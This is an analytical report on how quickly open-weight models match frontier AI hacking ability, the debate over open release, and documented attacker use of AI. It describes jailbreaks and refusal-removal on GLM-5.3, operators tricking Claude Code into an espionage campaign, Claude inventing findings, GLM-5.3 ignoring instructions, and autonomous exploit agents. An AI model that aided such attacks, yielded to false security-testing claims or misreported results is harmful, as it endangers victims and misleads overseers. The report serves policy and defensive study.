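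AISI tested models on short tasks and on simulated networks. The 70 short tasks cover areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight usually take an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. On the simulated networks, the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One of these is The Last Ones, the 32-step test that Mythos Preview was the first to complete.

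| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) | Almost 7 months (matches Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (matches Opus 4.5) | Over 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range excludes DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the long attack, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The range is still a reasonable guide to the threat, because an attacker can choose the best open-weight model for the job.

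The longer lag on The Last Ones is less certain, since AISI has only a few simulated networks. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or failed to plan that far ahead. Either way, skilled attackers could do the hard step themselves and hand the rest back to the model, so a stall hinders experts less than beginners. By July the best closed models were far ahead on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

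The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help with tasks the model sometimes completes, but not with tasks that include a step it can never get past. On short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

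### Exploit building and Kimi K3

AISI matched these open-weight models to closed ones from February or earlier, before the jump in April. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much of that jump GLM-5.2 had yet to match. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The benchmark divides exploit building into 16 milestones, and the score is the percentage of them that a model reaches across the 41 flaws. A model can score 21.4% without finishing an exploit, and GLM-5.2 finished none in a later round of testing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

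GLM-5.2's general ability would have been a poor guide to its score on ExploitBench. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working as an agent. However, those two models scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

The next strong open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier score for GLM-5.2 was about three points lower, so small differences between ExploitBench scores mean little. Kimi K3 did not finish an exploit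 for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models finished 20 on average.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, averaging 17 steps and completing the attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so AISI's matching method would give Kimi K3 a lag of about five months. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone first gives it access. In April, AISI had reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, although that model completed more steps on average.

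### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly more than the 83.8% Z.ai gave for Claude Mythos 5, but was well behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Nobody outside the company had verified these results at the time.

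| Model | First available (2026) | ExploitBench score | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, to chosen defenders | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, to chosen defenders | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, open weights | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, hosted | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | About August 28, open weights | 54.4% | Z.ai |

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 and published a warning on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that malicious actors now have access to models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is too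 small to show that either model is better. The counts also don't show how many different flaws each model exploited, because a model can succeed repeatedly on the same one.

Memorized answers may also have raised GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, which uses old flaws with public fixes. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes separate tests by Irregular in which the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. But memory cannot explain all of its results. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws in current software, and in one session it found several in part of a browser and combined them into a working exploit.

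The evidence on long attacks is less clear. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Neither result allows a direct comparison with Mythos Preview.

An open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in late August 2026, about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had forecast on June 2 that many other companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months, and the open-weight model came close less than three months after that forecast.

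For a typical organisation, 143 days was barely enough to patch a flaw before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If a partner reported the flaw within ten days of the launch, the software's maker took the full 90 days to fix it, and a customer installed the patch in the median 43 days, the customer would have been protected by day 143. Partners that joined in June had only 87 days. Independent researchers could not apply for access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models until October 6, more than five weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3.

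### What a lag in months leaves out

Release dates do not show how long developers had their models before anyone else. Anthropic's staff and some of its partners used Mythos Preview before April 7, so the capability was more than 143 days old when GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 before it released the weights.

Tests may overstate the lag if they don't get the best performance out of open-weight models. AISI did not tune the models it tested, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker can improve a model further by training it. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, which is the training a developer does after a model has learned from a very large body of text. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Anyone with enough computing power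 and expertise could in principle have begun similar training on GLM-5.2's weights in June. Probably few criminal groups could do this, but a state might, and outsiders would not necessarily find out.

An average lag may also stop being useful after a large jump. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jumps in April. Within the usual four to seven months, however, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The Straits Times reports that NIST, which includes CAISI, also placed GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems. But these results cover one jump and mostly one skill, so they are weak evidence of how soon an open-weight model will match Astra.

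A short lag can be a large gap in ability when the leading models improve quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks a little over a third as long.

CAISI measured the lag with the American models' outer filters switched off, to test their full ability, but an attacker using the public versions has to get past those filters. An open-weight model can therefore become more useful to an attacker than the best closed models before it matches their ability.

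### Distillation and stolen weights

A developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's test results support him. The model did well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits, and Anthropic's filters block the kind of answers that could have taught it to build them.

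The results fit the accusation but don't prove it, because Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put little effort into security tasks. If Kratsios meant Fable 5, Moonshot would also have had to work fast, because Fable 5 came out five weeks before Kimi K3.

If The Decoder is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of hacking skill by keeping examples of it out of competitors' training data. This protection seems limited. Z.ai writes that GLM-5.3's cyber capability grew faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. If so, a developer may not need another model's exploits to reach GLM-5.3's level. But this is Z.ai's own account, and it doesn't rule out that some training data came from other models.

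Stealing a leading model's weights would shorten the lag even more, since the thief would have the model itself. The reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview do not describe a theft of weights. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022, so the risk is real, but that model had no hacking ability and its developer had always planned to publish it.

Several routes to an equivalent model, each unlikely to succeed quickly, can together make a short lag likely. In Commey's model, the routes are independent and their rates add up. As an invented example, suppose an attacker would get an equivalent model through its own development at a rate of 0.5 per year, through distillation at 0.3 and through theft at 0.15. Development alone would take two years on average, but the three routes together have a rate of 0.95, which shortens the average to just over one year. Closing one route would lengthen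 the expected lag but leave the others open.

### The argument over open release

Critics of open release argue that it arms attackers and is irreversible. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. When they changed the weights to weaken the model's refusals, it kept most of its normal abilities. One skilled person can share such a modified copy with many people who could not make one themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with leading hacking skills, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

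Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. But government testers have found similar weaknesses. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

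Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. Fasano and colleagues report that their simple techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards, but UK AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely. For some types of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer of two models released six months apart. A hosted model's safeguards can therefore delay attackers, and its developer can repair them.

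Supporters of open release argue that it gives every defender a tool that no company can restrict or withdraw. AISI lists several benefits, including that defenders can adapt the model to their own work and run it without sending data to its developer. Hugging Face benefited from having access to an open-weight model in July, when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on the company. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

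Some people doubt that these models change much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and reports the security firm Aisle's claim that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle was promoting its own product, and its argument applies mainly to finding flaws, while GLM-5.3's largest gains were in exploiting them.

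Z.ai's two-week delay let selected security partners evaluate the model before its public release. But two weeks is only a third of the median time organisations take to install a patch. Most users would still have been exposed at release even if the partners had found flaws and software makers had fixed them on the first day.

### Whose access a restriction delays

Restricting access may delay small defenders more than capable attackers, as Commey argues, but it also holds back opportunistic attackers. In Commey's model, how much harm the opportunistic attackers would do matters more than how quickly capable attackers find a substitute.

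Commey tests this by varying the assumptions and finding the best of four policies each time. Permanent restriction is best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. That share falls from 25.3% when capable attackers are in the slowest quarter to 12.9% when they are in the fastest. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, but they suggest that "states will get it anyway" is an incomplete argument for open release.

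Safeguards can be worth including in an open-weight model even though experts can remove them. Commey's baseline assumption is that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's benefit to defenders by 13%. The 62% figure may be too high if copies without the safeguards circulate, since an opportunistic attacker then only has to download one.

The case for restriction weakens once capable attackers already have an equivalent model. Withholding another one then takes nothing away from them, but it may still hold back defenders. In this situation, Commey finds that open release with safeguards is better than restriction if

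yearly gain to defenders + other yearly benefits − added yearly misuse > discount rate × one-time loss

The one-time loss is the expected harm from being unable to recall the model. At Commey's illustrative values, the right-hand side is 0.13 and the added misuse is 0.21 a year, so permanence matters less in this example than continuing misuse by opportunistic attackers. Commey also stresses that a model can be an adequate substitute for one skill and not for another. GLM-5.3 weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, but not the case for withholding Astra's greater abilities.

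The value of a head start also depends on how quickly defenders use it. At Commey's baseline rates, even defenders with an endless head start have only a 72% chance of deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute. Those rates assume that attackers need just over a year on average. If they need an average of 4.7 months, about as long as GLM-5.3 took, the chance falls to 49%. If the substitute always arrives after exactly 4.7 months, the chance is 62%. The 49% and 62% figures assume that defenders take 4.8 months on average, slightly longer than a 90-day disclosure period followed by 43 days of installation.

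However, immediate open release is not the better choice just because defenders are slow to use a new model. When Commey adds a delay between the release of the weights and their effective use, immediate release beats giving defenders a head start only if defenders put the model to use sooner than capable attackers do. The evidence on patching suggests that defenders usually aren't faster.

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This assumption fails for an open-weight release, because both can download the model on the same day. For defenders who had no early access, the offensive window is then d − a, as with any general release. Anthropic's tests suggest that the attackers' conversion time can be very short when the flaws are already public. Its researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, to combine two known flaws into a working exploit.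 According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40. A less skilled attacker would probably need longer, but the median organisation takes 43 days to install a patch.

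## What attackers have done with new models so far

Attackers probably have an offensive window, because a model close to Mythos Preview is free to download and many organisations are slow to install patches. The best evidence that they have used this window would be a successful attack that needed skills earlier models lacked. Most known cases do not provide that evidence, because the attackers used ordinary public models, flaws that already had patches, or stolen passwords.

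### The espionage campaign of 2025

Criminals were using AI agents before the capability jumps of 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which the model did much more of the work. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, which was publicly available, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

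Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for flaws to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators got the model to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security companies. Anthropic and OpenAI now require identity checks for their less restricted models, which makes that kind of lie harder.

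Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. They relied mostly on freely available security tools. Defenders could use the same model at the time, so the attackers' advantage came from speed and scale, not from having a capability first.

Outsiders could check little of this account. AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because independent validation was limited. Anthropic's report does not name the victims or list technical traces that other investigators could look for, and the company could see only what the attackers did with Claude. The 80 to 90% figure also measures the model's share of the work, not its contribution to the result. A well-funded group might have broken into the same organisations more slowly without AI.

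CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* accepts that the campaign was significant but calls it one of the first confirmed cases of its kind and says such attacks are not widespread. It considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative. A single capable operator carried out that breach, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but still directing every stage.

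### Misuse by banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers less spectacular misuse. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches 13,873 observations of that activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Most of these accounts used AI to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware and 65% to make malicious code harder to detect, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. These proportions changed little during the year.

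Anthropic also gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This is weak evidence about attackers in general, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse and did not cover attackers who used other companies' models or ran open-weight ones themselves. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

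GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the software the group had built around the model, which let it carry out many steps in a row. Such software can shorten attackers' conversion time without a new model, and others can copy it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

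### How much AI helps less skilled attackers

AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, each with several steps. Half could use leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

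On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and the trial was probably too small to detect moderate effects. If novices made up half the sample, each arm had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on an 18-point difference could be as large as 22 points. Safeguards also slowed down the participants who had AI. Half of them encountered refusals, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up requests.

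Within months, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had struggled with the harder ones even with eight hours and a chatbot. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

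The second study did not measure how novices would do with the agent, and the simulated systems had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues still think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. If they are right, the important release for unskilled attackers was Opus 4.6, which came before Mythos Preview. It had been public since February, so attackers and defenders got it on the same day.

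### New flaws found with AI

In 2026, Google and Anthropic both reported cases in which attackers used AI to find or exploit flaws that were not publicly known. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in May, and Anthropic published its misuse report in September.

| Attacker | What AI contributed | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups working together (Google) | Helped find a flaw in a web administration tool and write an exploit | Planned for a mass attack, possibly prevented |
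| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two students (Anthropic) | More than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month | Attempts against government bodies, but no reported success with a new flaw |
| One French-speaking political hacker (Anthropic) | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in website software | At least four websites |

Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI, partly because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, which was later patched. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors probably interfered with the exploit. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second step of a login.

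The four websites are the clearest confirmed case of AI helping an attacker exploit an unknown flaw against real victims. They do not show that the attacker needed a leading model, since all the cyber misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Google did not think its Gemini model was involved in the criminals' zero-day, and Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google thought Claude Mythos was unlikely to have been involved either.

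Some attackers want access to restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, but this case suggests restrictions delayed at least one determined attacker.

The number of zero-days has risen, though not dramatically. Google counted an average of 11 a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. There were 22 in August alone. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, so more than half of the rise came from August. GLM-5.3's weights came out only at the end of that month, so the model can explain little of the rise. The count also includes flaws that attackers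 found without AI.

### The second window, after a fix

Publishing a patch closes the offensive window for people who install it and opens another for everyone else, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, as they can in *The Oracle's Gambit*. This is easier than searching a whole program for an unknown flaw. For each system,

exposure after a patch = time to install it − time to build an exploit from it

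whenever that number is positive. AI can shorten the second part by doing the comparison and writing the exploit, but it does much less to shorten the first.

In November 2026, Google reported finding an attacker's AI system, called exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet. The system compared popular website software before and after fixes to find flaws, wrote attacks, and launched them at sites that had not updated, all without human approval. Google had never before seen attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

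The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggests that some break-ins succeeded but does not show how many the system carried out by itself. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, attributes the operation to Russian speakers. Comments in one of the server's files were in Russian, which is some evidence of the operator's language but not of a link to any government. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

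Hindustan Times describes a case from late August in which two flaws in a system for managing office printers became public and researchers used AI to produce working attacks within a day. By the fourth day, according to a security firm that Google cites, an attacker was targeting hundreds of organisations, probably with AI's help. An organisation that got a patch on the day of disclosure and took the median 43 days to install it would have been exposed to the attacks for 39 days.

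Attackers can sometimes compare the flawed code with the fixed code before the official patch is released. In October, somebody published an early copy of the fix for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, along with a video of an attack. After the patch came out, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to test them while watching for real ones. AI can therefore take up defenders' time even when it fails to produce an attack.

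Broader measures also show exploitation getting faster, but most predate the jumps of 2026. Google put the mean time to exploit in 2025 at −7 days, but this figure combines attacks from before and after the patch, so it doesn't measure the length of the second window. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time for a flaw to join the American cyber agency's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. These times cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which by Rapid7's count were only 0.8% of disclosures in 2025, up from under 0.1% in 2022.

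### What a wave of fixes does to exposure

AI could enlarge this second window by increasing the number of patches, even if attackers got no faster. Suppose an organisation receives 10 patches a month and installs each after 43 days. About 14 patches are then waiting at any time (10 × 43/30). If AI doubles the number of patches to 20 a month and installation takes just as long, about 29 are waiting. If staff can install only 15 of those 20 each month, the backlog grows by five a month and each new patch waits longer.

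Some of these patches are more dangerous than others, and a single update can contain many fixes. Firefox users could get all 271 fixes from Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview by installing one update. The problem is worse for organisations that have to test each change separately or interrupt a service to install it. It is worst for equipment whose maker has stopped issuing patches. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the French supermarket systems that failed in an October cyberattack were older models that no longer received patches.

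More patches also do not necessarily lead to more attacks. Mosk found no rise in the number of exploited flaws at the firms with early access, perhaps because attackers could not work through the additional patches. A system like exploit_agent partly removes that limit because it can examine new patches around the clock. The wave of fixes would then be more dangerous than Mosk's results suggest.

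### The case that attackers do not need new models

Sceptics argue that defenders worry too much about AI-found zero-days because attackers already have easier ways in. CSIS calls fears of autonomous attacks understandable but misplaced. CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025, but most of the attacks used existing methods. On this view, AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

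Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still result from basic human and organisational failures, and other sources support this. In Rapid7's data, 43.9% of intrusions began with a valid account that had no second login step, and only 7% began with an exploited vulnerability. CSIS cites the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which found that weaknesses in how organisations manage logins played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. Even in Anthropic's 2026 cases, most intrusions by affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters began with stolen credentials.

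Attackers have been slow to get much from AI. States have used it to refine things they could already do. One Russian group built a language model into its malware, but CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness. AI-written criminal malware often contains errors that less skilled users cannot recognise. CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to benefit most, because they know enough to check a model's work but have lacked the staff to attack at scale.

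CSIS therefore recommends strengthening login controls, patching known flaws faster, and dividing networks so that one break-in does not expose everything. These measures help whichever model the attacker uses. They also help against undiscovered flaws, since an intruder who gets in through a new flaw still has to move through the network.

Security companies report very different figures for how intrusions begin. Mandiant found that exploits were the most common entry point in 2025, accounting for 32% of intrusions, over four times the share Rapid7 reported. The two companies investigate different clients and probably classify cases differently. Both sell security services, so neither has a random sample of attacks. Faster patching could therefore matter much more for some organisations than for others.

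Part of the sceptics' case applies only to zero-days, not to offensive windows in general. Known flaws also give attackers a window until organisations patch them, and exploit_agent was built to exploit such flaws.

### Whether past habits will last once strong models are cheap

Attackers may have relied on stolen passwords because exploits were expensive to build. If so, the small share of attacks that begin with an exploit is partly due to a cost that AI is now reducing, and is a poor guide to what attackers will do as that cost falls. CSIS allows for this possibility in writing that human operators remained central "for now". It wrote this after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but while access was still limited to selected companies. Google reported its first fully automated case in November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

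Attackers have also adopted some tools quickly. The developer of ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, published it in July 2026 for authorised security tests. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI. The developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies still circulate. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the internet.

ARTEX has no model of its own. Low-cost Chinese models were the most common in the versions that attackers ran, and the FBI says these models showed no visible safeguards once the user described a request as security testing. The kit lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

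Criminals may be able to use expensive models cheaply through other people's accounts. Help Net Security reports that intruders who stole access to companies' AI services ran up charges of over $100,000 in a day, and as much as $1 million in the worst cases. OpenAI spent close to that upper figure, $1.2 million, finding 948 Linux exploits. A thief could do less with the same spending, because the provider's safeguards still apply and the owner can cancel the stolen access, but these thefts weaken the argument that criminals cannot afford large searches for exploits.

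Faster attacks also make some defences less useful. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products could not detect it. Attackers used to have to spend time replacing malware once it was detected. If that work takes little human effort, defenders gain less time from each detection.

According to Google, the tools trade stealth for speed and leave traces that investigators can recognise, and the models still make up details and even targets. Google expects these problems to shrink as the models improve. For now, a well-monitored organisation has a good chance of noticing such an attack but little time to respond.

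The sceptics' advice to concentrate on basic security therefore still holds, but organisations have less time to follow it. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system, India's cyber agency now asks organisations to fix it within 12 hours where feasible. The median time in Verizon's study was 43 days.
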